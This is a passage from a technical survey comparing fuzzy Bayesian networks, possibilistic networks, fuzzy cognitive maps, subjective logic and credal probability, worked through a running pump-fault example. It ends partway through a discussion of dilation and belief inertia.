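Most risk studies that call their method a fuzzy Bayesian network convert each fuzzy entry into a single number and then run ordinary Bayesian software. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Comprehensive Risk Assessment Model Based on Fuzzy Bayesian Belief Network*, did this for a high-speed railway between Ankara and Istanbul. Seven experts with 8 to 24 years' experience of international construction used an eleven-word scale to judge the probabilities in a network of 91 nodes and 111 links. The researchers translated each word into a trapezoidal fuzzy number, weighted the experts by ability and reliability, averaged the numbers and replaced each average with its centroid, the balance point of the shape.

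They chose the centroid because it loses little information compared with other conversions, but it still loses the whole spread. The pump's triangles are symmetrical, so their centroids are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the network returns 0.22 and 0.636. It would return exactly the same if the fitters had put the fault rate between 0.19 and 0.21. Dang and colleagues note that fuzzy theory is then only a way of turning expert opinion into numbers and provides no measure of uncertainty for the system as a whole. An analyst who wants a single number at the end can convert the final answer instead, after reading its range. (For the pump's leak this gives 0.2225, so the order of the steps hardly affects the number itself.)

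Fuzzy probability remains a popular way to collect opinions. *Analyzing human factors affecting severe maternal morbidity (SMM) using fuzzy Bayesian network* used a five-word scale to collect estimates from 18 experts in two Iranian cities because there were no data on how often the basic errors occur. *A novel approach to managing uncertainty in risk assessment*, a study of spherical tanks for liquefied petroleum gas, asked six experts to state a likelihood in words and their confidence in it. It weighted the experts by job title, education and experience, which gave the process safety expert the smallest weight.

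### Possibilistic networks

A possibilistic network has the same kind of graph as a Bayesian network but uses possibilities instead of probabilities. Each state has a possibility between 0 and 1 that measures how compatible it is with what is known. In every row of a node's table, at least one state must have possibility 1, meaning that nothing counts against it. The possibility of an event is the largest possibility among its states, whereas the probability of an event is the sum of its states' probabilities. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite event.

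In the pump example, a fault has possibility 0.3 and no fault has possibility 1. A leak has possibility 1 with the fault and 0.15 without it, and staying dry has possibility 0.4 with the fault and 1 without it. The values below 1 are the upper ends of the credal intervals. The more probable state in each distribution gets 1 because at least one state must have possibility 1.

A minimum-based network combines the entries for a complete state by taking the smallest, and a product-based network multiplies them.

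| State | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, leak | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fault, dry | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| No fault, leak | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No fault, dry | 1 | 1 |

In both versions, the possibility of a leak is 0.3, the larger of 0.3 and 0.15, and the necessity of a dry pump is 0.7.

The probability of a leak can exceed the network's 0.3, even though each entry that went in was a legitimate upper limit. A fleet with a fault rate of 0.3, in which every faulty pump leaks and sound pumps leak with probability 0.15, is consistent with all the entries and has a leak probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.405. Even if faulty pumps leak with probability 0.8 at most, as in the credal example, the figure is 0.345. The network gives a lower value because it counts only the most plausible way for a leak to occur. Reading the same entries as plausibilities and combining them with Dempster's rule gives 0.405,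 the correct limit. An operator therefore cannot rely on the possibilistic result as a safety bound, and the shortfall can be larger in a network with more causes for the same effect.

The two versions differ in how they condition on the pump leak. *An Approximate Propagation Algorithm for Product-Based Possibilistic Networks* (Ajroud, Omri and colleagues) states that this is their only difference. The product-based version divides by the possibility of the observation, much as Bayes' theorem divides by its probability. A fault then has a possibility of 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 and no fault has a possibility of 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, so the necessity of a fault is 0.5. The minimum-based rule, used in *Possibilistic networks with locally weighted knowledge bases* (Benferhat and Smaoui, 2005), raises the most plausible remaining state to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. No fault stays at 0.15, so the necessity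 of a fault is 0.85. Neither figure is a lower limit on the probability of a fault, because the entries allow a fault rate of zero.

The minimum-based rule can also produce abrupt changes. As the possibility of a leak from a sound pump rises from 0.15 to 0.29, the necessity of a fault given a leak falls gradually from 0.85 to 0.71. At 0.3 the two explanations tie, so both get possibility 1 and the necessity of a fault drops to zero. With the product-based rule, the necessity falls smoothly from 0.03 to zero between 0.29 and 0.3.

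This behaviour makes sense if the degrees only rank the states. The minimum and maximum depend only on order, so any relabelling of the scale that preserves the order and keeps the ends at 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. For forward reasoning, the minimum-based network therefore needs only a ranking, for example that a fault is less plausible than no fault, and that a leak from a sound pump is less plausible still. The product-based version needs degrees whose ratios are meaningful.

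Benferhat and Smaoui also show that experts can state the entries as rules with a minimum certainty, which is 1 minus a possibility. The pump's tables become "there is no fault" with certainty 0.7, "a sound pump is dry" with 0.85 and "a faulty pump leaks" with 0.6. For a variable with many causes, a few such rules can replace a table too large to write down.

Inference in possibilistic networks is quick in polytrees and NP-complete in other graphs. Ajroud and colleagues adapted loopy message passing to product-based networks and tested it on 1,000 random graphs of 30 nodes. The messages converged within 20 rounds in 91 per cent of the graphs, and 92 per cent of the resulting possibility degrees were within 0.01 of the exact values. This share fell to 83 per cent on two-layer networks of diseases and symptoms. Benferhat and Smaoui later extended possibilistic networks to interventions.

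### Fuzzy cognitive maps

Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps in 1986. The nodes are concepts, each with an activation level, usually between 0 and 1, and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that the cause raises the effect, and a negative weight means that the cause lowers it. The graph may contain loops, so a map can represent the case in which water from a leaking seal gets into the bearing and produces the fault. An ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent such a loop without a separate copy of each variable for each time step.

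A computer runs the map in steps. At each step, every concept adds up the levels of its causes, multiplied by their weights, and squashes the total back into the range from 0 to 1:

new level of i = f( sum over causes j of wⱼᵢ × level of j ), with f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cx))

The constant c sets how steep the squashing curve is. (Some versions also add the concept's own previous level to the sum.)

Suppose a fault increases leaks with weight 0.7, leaks increase faults with weight 0.5, leaks prompt repairs with weight 0.8, and repairs reduce faults with weight −0.6. The following run uses c = 1 and starts with the fault fully present and no leaks or repairs.

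| Step | Fault | Leak | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.668 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.587 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.588 | 0.615 |
| 6 | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.615 |

After step 6 the levels no longer change at three decimals, so the map has reached a fixed point. It would have reached the same point from any start, including one with no fault, so the fixed point cannot be used to infer the pump's initial condition. With c = 1, the slope of the curve never exceeds a quarter, so every step brings any two runs closer together if the absolute weights into each concept total less than 4. The largest total here is 1.1.

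The value 0.583 is also not the probability of a leak. It has no unit and depends on a curve that the analyst chose for convenience. With c = 5 and the same weights, the map settles at 0.258 for the fault, 0.712 for the leak and 0.945 for repairs. If the analyst replaces the curve with an on/off switch (a concept is on if its total is above zero), the map never settles. It alternates between a leak alone and a fault with repairs but no leak.

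Comparing two runs is more informative. When repairs are held at zero, the fault settles at 0.574 instead of 0.481 with c = 1, and at 0.917 instead of 0.258 with c = 5. The fault gets worse without repairs under both curves, but the increase is about seven times as large with c = 5. Runs can therefore show the direction of the effect that a set of assumptions implies once the feedback loops have settled, which isn't always obvious from the diagram. They can't show whether the assumptions are right, how long anything takes, or how probable an outcome is, and the method has no counterpart to Bayes' theorem for reasoning from an observed leak to the fault.

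*A Token-FCM based risk assessment method for complex engineering designs* (2025) sets the starting level of each concept in a fuzzy cognitive map by combining experts' verbal ratings of how often a design risk occurs, how severe it is and how easily it can be detected. Setting these levels carefully is worthwhile only if the map's outcome depends on them, which an analyst can check by running the map from several different starting levels.

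### Where the degrees come from

The most common complaint about all these methods is that there is no agreed way to measure a degree of membership, or any standard test of what a membership of 0.7 means. A probability of 0.7, by contrast, means that about 70 in 100 faulty pumps leak, or that 70 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the pump leaks. Kutej and Rass found that fuzzy methods suit vague expert knowledge, especially where data are scarce, but that they lack universal calibration standards and that practitioners find degrees of membership harder to support with evidence than probabilities. They think this has limited the use of fuzzy methods in regulated fields that require standardised figures.

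The choice of scale can matter a great deal. *Measuring and optimizing the urban community resilience against public health emergencies*, a study of Nanjing, uses a seven-word scale whose lowest word, "very low", is the trapezoid (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2), with a centroid of 0.078. If a fitter calls the pump's fault rate "very low" and means 1 in 100, the network would use nearly 8 in 100. With leak probabilities of 0.7 for a faulty pump and 0.1 for a sound one, the probability of a fault given a leak becomes 0.37 instead of 0.07. The scale also has no word for 1 in 10,000, although many serious accidents are rarer than that. The study gives more weight to experts whose ratings are close to the average, so the one person who knows about a hidden defect would get the least weight.

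One reply is that psychologists can measure membership. Halliwell and colleagues cite experiments, notably by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues in 1986, in which fuzzy sets obtained from people's judgements modelled everyday probability words reasonably well. But they also cite studies in which people attached very different numbers to the same word, as Kent's colleagues did to "serious possibility". A curve measured on one fitter may accurately record what that fitter means, but it is a poor standard for other fitters.

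Another reply gives the degrees a probabilistic meaning by treating a fuzzy number as a stack of confidence intervals, in which the cut at height α contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. This makes the inputs testable, but the guarantee weakens when they are combined. If each of the pump's three half-height cuts has an even chance of containing its true entry, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three do is only 1 in 8. The leak's half-height cut is therefore no longer guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 1/2.

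The degrees can also come from data, if the membership of a value is its likelihood divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting value. For 1 fault in 8 pumps, the likelihood of a fault rate θ is proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁷, which peaks at 0.125. A rate of 0.3 then has membership 0.50, whereas the triangle used above gave it zero. This seems to me the strongest reply where there are counts, but it doesn't help with experts' words, which are the reason most analysts use fuzzy methods.

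## Subjective logic and opinion networks

In subjective logic each degree corresponds to an amount of evidence, which gives it a clearer meaning than a degree of fuzzy membership. Audun Jøsang introduced the method in 1997. It adds a prior probability to the masses of Dempster-Shafer theory, so an analyst can enter "I don't know" and still get a single probability. The analyst has to choose that prior carefully, because a poor choice in the pump example gives a probability of 0.875 instead of 0.636 that a leaking pump has the fault.

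### Opinions

An opinion about a yes-or-no claim consists of a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a. The base rate is the probability the claim would have without any evidence about the case. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the claim, which gives the projected probability:

P = b + a × u

The pump's masses carry over unchanged. With every base rate at 0.5, the projected probabilities are the Bayesian estimates.

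| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump has the fault | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| It leaks, given the fault | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| It leaks, given no fault | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In *Predictive Reasoning in Subjective Bayesian Networks*, Ivanovska and Jøsang give the example of a doctor who examines a patient for depression. The doctor finds a tenth of the evidence inconclusive and the rest two to one in favour of the diagnosis, so the opinion has belief 0.6, disbelief 0.3 and uncertainty u = 0.1. Five per cent of the population has depression, so the projected probability is 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.605. If the whole examination had been inconclusive, the opinion would have been vacuous (u = 1) and the probability would have stayed at 0.05. An opinion with u = 0 is an ordinary probability.

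The base rate also solves a problem with how older logics treat "I don't know". *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013) gives the example of many coin tosses whose outcomes are unknown. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, the claim that they all came up heads is "undefined", however many tosses there are. If the analyst instead gives each toss a vacuous opinion with base rate 0.5, the base rates multiply, and ten heads in a row have a probability of about 0.001.

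Experts can choose an opinion from a grid of nine degrees of likelihood and five of confidence. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, a conference tutorial (Jøsang, 2016), maps the grid onto numbers. Some squares have no matching opinion because, with little evidence, the probability has to stay near the base rate. For example, a doctor who is very uncertain cannot call tuberculosis likely in a patient, because the disease is rare.

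### Opinions as Beta distributions

Suppose someone has made r observations in favour of a claim and s against it. The opinion is then

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

where W is the weight of the prior, which Jøsang normally sets to 2. The matching distribution is Beta(r + Wa, s + W(1 − a)). For the fault, r = 1 and s = 7, which is what the inspectors found, and the distribution is the familiar Beta(2, 8). Its mean always equals the projected probability.

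The match is exact once the analyst has fixed W and the base rate. The distribution alone doesn't determine the opinion, because the opinion (0.16, 0.64, 0.2) with a base rate of 0.2 also gives Beta(2, 8).

An opinion amounts to the interval from Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, here 0.1 to 0.3, with one point in it marked as the estimate. The base rate determines that point by setting how the two imaginary observations are divided between "fault" and "no fault".

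### From fault to leak

Forward reasoning, which Jøsang calls deduction, combines the opinion about the cause with the opinions in the table. Jøsang's 2013 draft book defines it with nine cases. Ivanovska and Jøsang reduce them to a short procedure, which gives the same result for the pump. The calculation here uses a base rate of 0.5 for both the fault and the leak.

1. Take the projected probability from the Bayesian network, 0.22.
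2. Work out the leak opinion for a pump about which nothing is known. Its projected probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Give it as much uncertainty as possible without letting the belief in a leak fall below 0.05 or the disbelief below 0.2, the smallest values in the table. The result is (0.05, 0.25, 0.7).
3. Average the uncertainties, using the fault opinion as weights: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.23.
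4. Find the belief from the projected probability: 0.22 − 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.105. The disbelief is the remaining 0.665.

The limit in step 2 comes from Pearl and avoids the defect he found in Dempster's rule. When nothing is known about the fault, the belief in a leak is 0.05 instead of 0.03.

The leak opinion ranges from 0.105 to 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. This range is not a bound, because the credal interval extends to 0.345.

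The effect's base rate is a matter of convention. Ivanovska and Jøsang let the analyst either supply it or calculate it from the cause's base rate, and the 2016 tutorial calculates it:

a(leak) = a(fault) × P(leak given fault) + a(no fault) × P(leak given no fault)

For the pump, this gives a leak base rate of 0.38 instead of 0.5. The base rate appears on both sides of the equation because the projected probabilities on the right depend on it. The leak opinion becomes (0.120, 0.655, 0.225), with a projected probability of 0.206. The difference is small here, but the choice of base rate alone can make two programs give different results for the same inputs.

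### From leak to fault

Jøsang calls backward reasoning abduction. The analyst first inverts the table with Bayes' theorem, using the fault's base rate as the prior:

P(F | L) = a × 0.7 / (a × 0.7 + (1 − a) × 0.1)

With a = 0.5 this is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875, whereas the Bayesian network gave 0.636. The formula does not use the fault opinion (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), so the eight inspected pumps do not affect the result. In effect, the analyst has assumed that half of all pumps have the fault.

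The remedy is to set the fault's base rate to its projected probability, 0.2, before inverting, which gives the Bayesian answer of 0.636. If the leak's base rate is derived from the fault's, as in the tutorial, the answer is 0.7. The fault opinion itself must keep its original base rate, because using the new one there would count the inspections twice and lower the projected probability to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14.

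In the depression example, the base rate holds statistics about the population and the opinion holds evidence about one patient. The inspectors' counts are statistics about a fleet, so they belong in the base rate when the analyst is diagnosing one leaking pump. If a fitter has also examined that pump, the analyst has to do the abduction first and then combine its result with the fitter's opinion.

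Base rates can strongly affect a conclusion even when the evidence seems strong. In an example from the 2013 draft, analysts must judge whether a neighbouring country plans no aggression, minor operations or an invasion, with base rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their spies are sure that troops are moving, but are evenly split between minor movements and full mobilisation. Ordinary probabilistic abduction gives "no aggression" a probability of 0.54. With equal base rates, the probability would be about 0.21.

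The uncertainty of an abduced opinion comes from a rule of thumb. For a probability of 0.636 and a base rate of 0.2, the largest possible uncertainty is 0.364 / 0.8 = 0.455. The analyst multiplies it by a factor that grows with the uncertainty in the table and with the table's irrelevance, meaning 1 minus the difference between the two leak probabilities, here 0.4. For the pump the factor is

0.2 × (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4) + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.472

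The uncertainty is therefore 0.215, and the opinion is (0.593, 0.192, 0.215). The opinion would be the same if the inspectors had opened 8,000 pumps instead of 8, because a base rate has no uncertainty of its own. The matching Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 0.15, whereas the approximate formula of Nakamura and colleagues, which accounts for uncertainty about the fault rate, gave about 0.24.

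### Discounting a source

An opinion belongs to someone, and a second person may not fully trust its owner. Subjective logic represents trust as another opinion, about whether the source is reliable. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the standard rule for weakening a source's opinion. If t is the belief part of the trust, then

belief = t × b, disbelief = t × d, uncertainty = 1 − t × (b + d)

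Suppose a manager's trust in a fitter is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the fitter's opinion that a particular pump has the fault is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The manager's opinion is then (0.56, 0.07, 0.37). With the fleet's 0.2 as the base rate, the projected probability is 0.634. It would be 0.82 if the manager trusted the fitter completely.

Under this rule distrust has the same effect as ignorance, so a report from a fitter known to be careless is treated the same as one from a stranger. Jøsang's draft also has a version for sources who tend to report the opposite of the truth, and one that replaces t with the projected probability of the trust opinion, 0.8 here, which gives (0.64, 0.08, 0.28). *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, by Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, explores further alternatives based on a geometric reading of opinions. For the manager, the two rules calculated here give fault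 probabilities that differ by 0.06.

Trust weakens along a chain. If the manager hears the fitter's opinion only through a foreman, and each trusts the next to degree 0.7, the belief in a fault falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.39. Two foremen may also report the same thing because both spoke to the same fitter, and a manager who combines their reports as independent evidence counts the fitter's opinion twice. Jøsang avoids this by first combining the two chains of trust in the fitter, then applying the fitter's opinion once. That works only if the manager knows about the fitter, so the foremen have to pass on who told them as well as what they concluded.

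### Subjective networks

A subjective network combines a trust network of people, whose arrows lead from the analyst through intermediaries to the sources, with a causal network whose tables contain opinions. In the tutorial's example, an analyst receives opinions about a variable X from two advisers, discounts each according to how much the analyst trusts the adviser, and fuses the results. The analyst then deduces opinions about Y, an effect of X, and about an effect of Y.

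For the pump, the manager's discounted opinion (0.56, 0.07, 0.37) replaces the fault opinion. With a base rate of 0.2 for the fault and 0.5 for the leak, deduction gives a leak opinion of (0.358, 0.397, 0.245) and a probability of 0.48. If the manager trusted the fitter completely, the probability would be 0.59. None of the other approaches has a standard way to represent this information about sources, although someone building a Bayesian network can add a variable for the fitter's reliability.

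Network builders can also attach opinions to single arrows. Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues, in *Subjective Networks*, describe an expert who can judge the chance of military aggression given troop movements or given political relations, but not given both together. Their fused networks derive an opinion about aggression from each judgement and then combine the two. This avoids large tables, but the projected probabilities may not form a Bayesian network over the same graph.

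Recent uses include machine learning, where *PaTAS* (2025) passes trust opinions through neural networks and *CUBICS* (2026) uses deduction to estimate how well safety-relevant components perform. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies opinions to the claims in a safety case while the system runs.

### Where the operators approximate

The projected probabilities in forward reasoning are correct in the sense that they agree with a Bayesian network that uses the mean of each entry. The uncertainty is harder to determine because, as Ivanovska and colleagues point out, infinitely many opinions share the same projected probability. For the pump, (0.22, 0.78, 0) and (0, 0.56, 0.44) both give a leak the probability 0.22, and so does every mixture of them. An extra rule is needed to select one, and the rule used in deduction gives an uncertainty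 of 0.23.

The second-order Bayesian calculation gave the leak rate a standard deviation of 0.095. The Beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation corresponds to the opinion (0.164, 0.724, 0.112). The opinion produced by deduction has twice that uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.13. In the pump example, then, the subjective-logic operators overstate uncertainty in forward reasoning and understate it in backward reasoning.

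Multiplying opinions causes similar trouble. Two vacuous opinions with base rate 0.5 correspond to two uniform distributions. The product of two independent uniform variables has a standard deviation of 0.22, but multiplying the opinions gives a distribution with one of 0.25. Jøsang's draft also offers two methods for combining one sensor's opinion about an egg's sex with another's opinion about a mutation. One leaves an uncertainty of 0.02 and the other 0.09. Jøsang recommends the larger because it preserves more uncertainty, which is sensible but doesn't show that 0.09 is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) uses Monte Carlo simulation to test how accurate such approximations are.

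The method cannot handle some graphs. Suppose a fault causes vibration, and both the fault and the vibration cause leaks, so that the arrow from fault to leak bypasses the vibration. Deducing an opinion about the leak requires a joint opinion about the fault and the vibration. Ivanovska and Jøsang had no way to obtain one, because multiplication requires independent variables and the vibration depends on the fault. An ordinary Bayesian network can handle this graph.

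### Objections and replies

Warren (2014), in *A Critique of Three Decision Support Techniques*, advised Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation against using subjective logic for defence decisions. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty must add up to 1, as Warren's first equation states, but Warren breaks this rule when arguing that the projected probability can exceed 1. Warren's example has a belief of 0.9, an uncertainty of 0.55 and a base rate of 0.5, which gives a projected probability of 1.175, but the belief and uncertainty alone add up to 1.45. The same mistake produces the combined belief of 1.33 that Warren obtains from two experts who each have a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.8.

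An expert may naturally say "very likely, but I'm quite unsure", so an interviewer who asks for projected probability and uncertainty separately will collect impossible opinions. With a base rate of 0.5, for example, a projected probability of 0.9 allows an uncertainty of at most 0.2. It is probably safer to ask experts for a best estimate and the number of cases they have seen.

Warren also objects that adding a × u only raises the belief, when a margin of error should extend in both directions. But the belief is not an estimate. In the pump records, the raw fault proportion is 0.125, while the belief is 0.1 and the disbelief 0.7. The base rate determines how the remaining 0.2 is divided between "fault" and "no fault".

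Another complaint is that combining two experts who each have a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4 gives a belief of 0.75, higher than either expert's. This is reasonable in terms of counts, since each expert has three observations in favour and none against, and pooling them gives 6 / 8 = 0.75. It would be wrong if both had seen the same three cases, and Jøsang has a separate averaging rule for shared evidence.

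Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) make a better-founded complaint in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, that the link between opinions and Beta distributions changed from paper to paper. The 1997 version maps the fault opinion to Beta(1.5, 4.5), with a mean of 0.25, and the version from 2003 onwards maps it to Beta(2, 8). Jøsang's 2016 tutorial keeps the later version, so the change now matters mainly to people using old formulas or software.

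Dezert and colleagues also argue that an opinion is little more than a simple belief function under a new name. Its belief, disbelief and uncertainty do contain exactly the same information as belief and plausibility. The base rate is a real addition, but it also caused the error in abduction. Dezert and colleagues reject the fusion rule as well, because it adds up evidence instead of intersecting sets as Dempster's rule does.

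A harder objection to answer is that, if opinions are Beta distributions, a second-order Bayesian network can reason exactly from the same inputs, without a rule of thumb for the uncertainty at each step. Ivanovska and colleagues reply that the exact answer is generally not a Beta distribution, and that matching it numerically for evidence about effects is feasible only in the smallest networks. Their reply is now weaker for forward reasoning, because Nakamura and colleagues have a fast method, but they too have only an approximation for evidence about effects.

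## How each approach represents not knowing

Suppose the operator buys a new type of pump that nobody has inspected, so there is no evidence about whether a given pump has the fault. A Bayesian network needs a number for P(F), and a uniform prior supplies 1/2. Cuzzolin counts this among the serious limitations of Bayesian reasoning, which in his view cannot represent an absence of data. The other approaches let the analyst enter a vacuous assessment instead. They differ in how describing the problem differently affects that ignorance and in how evidence reduces it.

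### Splitting the fault in two

An engineer remarks that "fault" covers two things, a bad seal and a bad motor. The uniform prior now covers three states, so the probability of a fault rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about the pump. (If one pump can have both defects there are four states, and the probability is 3/4.)

If an analyst splits "fault" into two states, its probability interval of 0 to 1 does not change. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mass of 1 on the whole set of states gives "fault" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 however finely the analyst divides it. In possibility theory, if every state has possibility 1, "fault" also has possibility 1, because it takes the largest possibility among the faulty states. In subjective logic, a vacuous opinion still has an uncertainty of 1 after the split, but if the analyst spreads the base rate evenly over the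 states, the base rate of "fault" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does its projected probability.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives a starker example, an urn of marbles of unknown colours. Spreading probability evenly over "black" and "not black" gives black a probability of 1/2, but spreading it evenly over the eleven basic colour words of English gives 1/11. The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) discusses a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. The probability of a side under 1 metre is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, but 1/4 if we spread it evenly over the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square metres. Bradley notes that no single coherent probability can stay the same under every such redescription.

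Defenders of splitting probability evenly reply that there is often one natural way to describe the possibilities, and they have found ways to identify it for some of the classic puzzles. The philosopher James Joyce answers that even a perfect method for choosing the description would not help, because the mistake is to derive an exact probability from evidence that does not support one.

### What one leak teaches

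Now a pump of the new type leaks. The chances of a leak with and without the fault are the same as before, and a bad seal and a bad motor cause leaks equally often. The table gives the probability of a fault before and after the leak. The range runs from belief to plausibility for belief functions, and from necessity to possibility for the possibilistic network.

| Approach | Before, one kind of fault | Before, two kinds | After a leak, one kind | After a leak, two kinds |
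|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| Credal | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Belief functions, Dempster's rule | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Possibilistic | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Subjective logic, projected | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.93 |

Belief changes quickly under Dempster's rule because combining any mass function with a vacuous one leaves it unchanged, so the result depends only on the evidence from the leak. The split changes that result slightly, from 0.82 to 0.84, because the rule treats the leak figures for bad seals and bad motors as separate pieces of evidence and combines more of them when there are more categories.

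Observing a leak leaves the credal network's probability interval for a fault at 0 to 1. A leak has probability 0.7 if there is a fault and 0.1 if there is not, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 7. This moves a prior of 1/8 to 1/2, and a prior of 1 in 700 to about 0.01. Because the credal set contains every prior from 0 to 1, the updated set contains every posterior from 0 to 1, and further leaks would not narrow it. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) proves that credal updating never narrows an interval of 0 to 1, provided every distribution in the set gives the evidence at least some minimum probability above 0. Philosophers call this effect belief inertia.

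According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the inertia did not trouble Walley, who thought a vacuous starting point should lead to a vacuous conclusion. He recommended starting close to vacuous instead, which works well for the pump. If the fault has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and the pump shows three independent symptoms, each seven times as probable with the fault as without it, the interval narrows to 0.78 to 1.00. The lower end depends heavily on the choice of 0.01, though, and would be 0.26 with a starting value of 0.001.

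### Learning a rate from counts

Inertia can also affect a rate estimated from many observations. Vallinder, following Joyce, imagines a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. If the credal set contains every prior for the bias, the probability of heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1. For example, the prior Beta(4009, 1) is equivalent to having already seen 4,009 heads and one tail, and after the 1,000 tosses it still gives a 0.9 probability of heads on the next toss. Joyce accepts this result, on the grounds that someone who knows nothing about a coin also has no settled view on how the tosses should change their mind.

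Joyce mentions excluding priors that start too near 0 or 1 as a possible solution, but does not endorse it. Vallinder proves that the range still does not shrink, because a prior can start at a moderate value and be arbitrarily resistant to evidence. A prior equivalent to 8.9 million imaginary heads and 1.1 million imaginary tails starts at 0.89 and is still at 0.89 after the thousand tosses. Vallinder then suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails, but this can't be enough, since the same prior would pass a limit of 9 to 1. Limiting the total number of imaginary tosses does work.

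The imprecise Dirichlet model sets such a limit with the number s. With s = 2, the interval for the fault rate is 0 to 1 before anyone inspects a pump, 0.1 to 0.3 after 1 fault in 8 pumps, and 0.122 to 0.146 after 10 in 80. The model starts with no information about the next pump, but it avoids inertia because s fixes how fast it learns. Bradley describes priors of this kind by two numbers, a starting value and a speed of learning, and argues that a large class of imprecise models built from them avoids the problem.

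Inspection reports can move both ends of the interval away from 0 and 1 only if the inspectors never err. In that case, one sound report rules out the possibility that every pump is faulty. If inspectors sometimes report a faulty pump as sound, even once in a thousand inspections, it does not. The set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that every pump is faulty, and under these priors all seven sound reports can be explained as errors. The upper end of the interval then returns to 1 whatever the counts, while the lower end stays at about 0.1 after 1 fault in 8 inspections. If inspectors can also report a sound pump as faulty, the lower end falls to 0 too. An analyst whose inspectors can err therefore has to exclude the most extreme priors to get an informative interval.

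Choosing s is a judgement, and this weakens one argument for imprecision. Joyce recommends sets of probabilities because beliefs should go no further than the evidence. Vallinder replies that, before any evidence arrives, this rule admits nearly every prior for nearly every claim, so almost no belief could change in response to later evidence. Excluding some priors lets beliefs change, but it goes beyond the evidence, much as a Bayesian does by choosing a single prior. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma. It is a bigger problem for a theory of ideal belief than for a risk analyst, who can defend s = 2 as a cautious convention and show how the answer changes with s = 10.

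### Dilation

Evidence can also make a credal interval wider. In 1993 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman investigated this effect, called dilation, in depth. Take two coins, one fair and one whose probability of heads, π, could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody tosses both out of sight and reports only that they match. Then

P(fair coin shows heads | match) = 0.5π / (0.5π + 0.5(1 − π)) = π

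The fair coin had a probability of exactly 1/2 before the report, and credal updating gives it the interval from 0 to 1 afterwards. A report that the coins differ would give a probability of 1 − π, and so the same interval.

| Method | Fair coin before | Fair coin after "match" | Unknown coin before | Unknown coin after "match" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credal updating | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
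| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose a pump's fault rate is known to be 0.2, but its warning lamp may be wired backwards, so that it lights when there is no fault. If the analyst has no idea which wiring is more probable, then after seeing the lamp, lit or dark, they can say only that the probability of a fault is between 0 and 1. If the chance of correct wiring is between 0.4 and 0.6, a lit lamp gives a fault probability between 0.14 and 0.27.

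The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows that imprecise probabilities are a mistake. His example is a fair coin with a claim written on one side and its denial on the other. The true one is on the heads side, but you know nothing about the claim, and paint hides which side is heads.

1. Before the toss, your probability for heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair.
2. If you have a vacuous view of the claim, then seeing the claim face up gives heads the interval from 0 to 1, and seeing its denial face up does the same.
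3. If you know now what your opinion will be after you learn more, you should already hold that opinion. (Philosophers call this the reflection principle.)
4. So your probability for heads should already be 0 to 1, which contradicts the first step.

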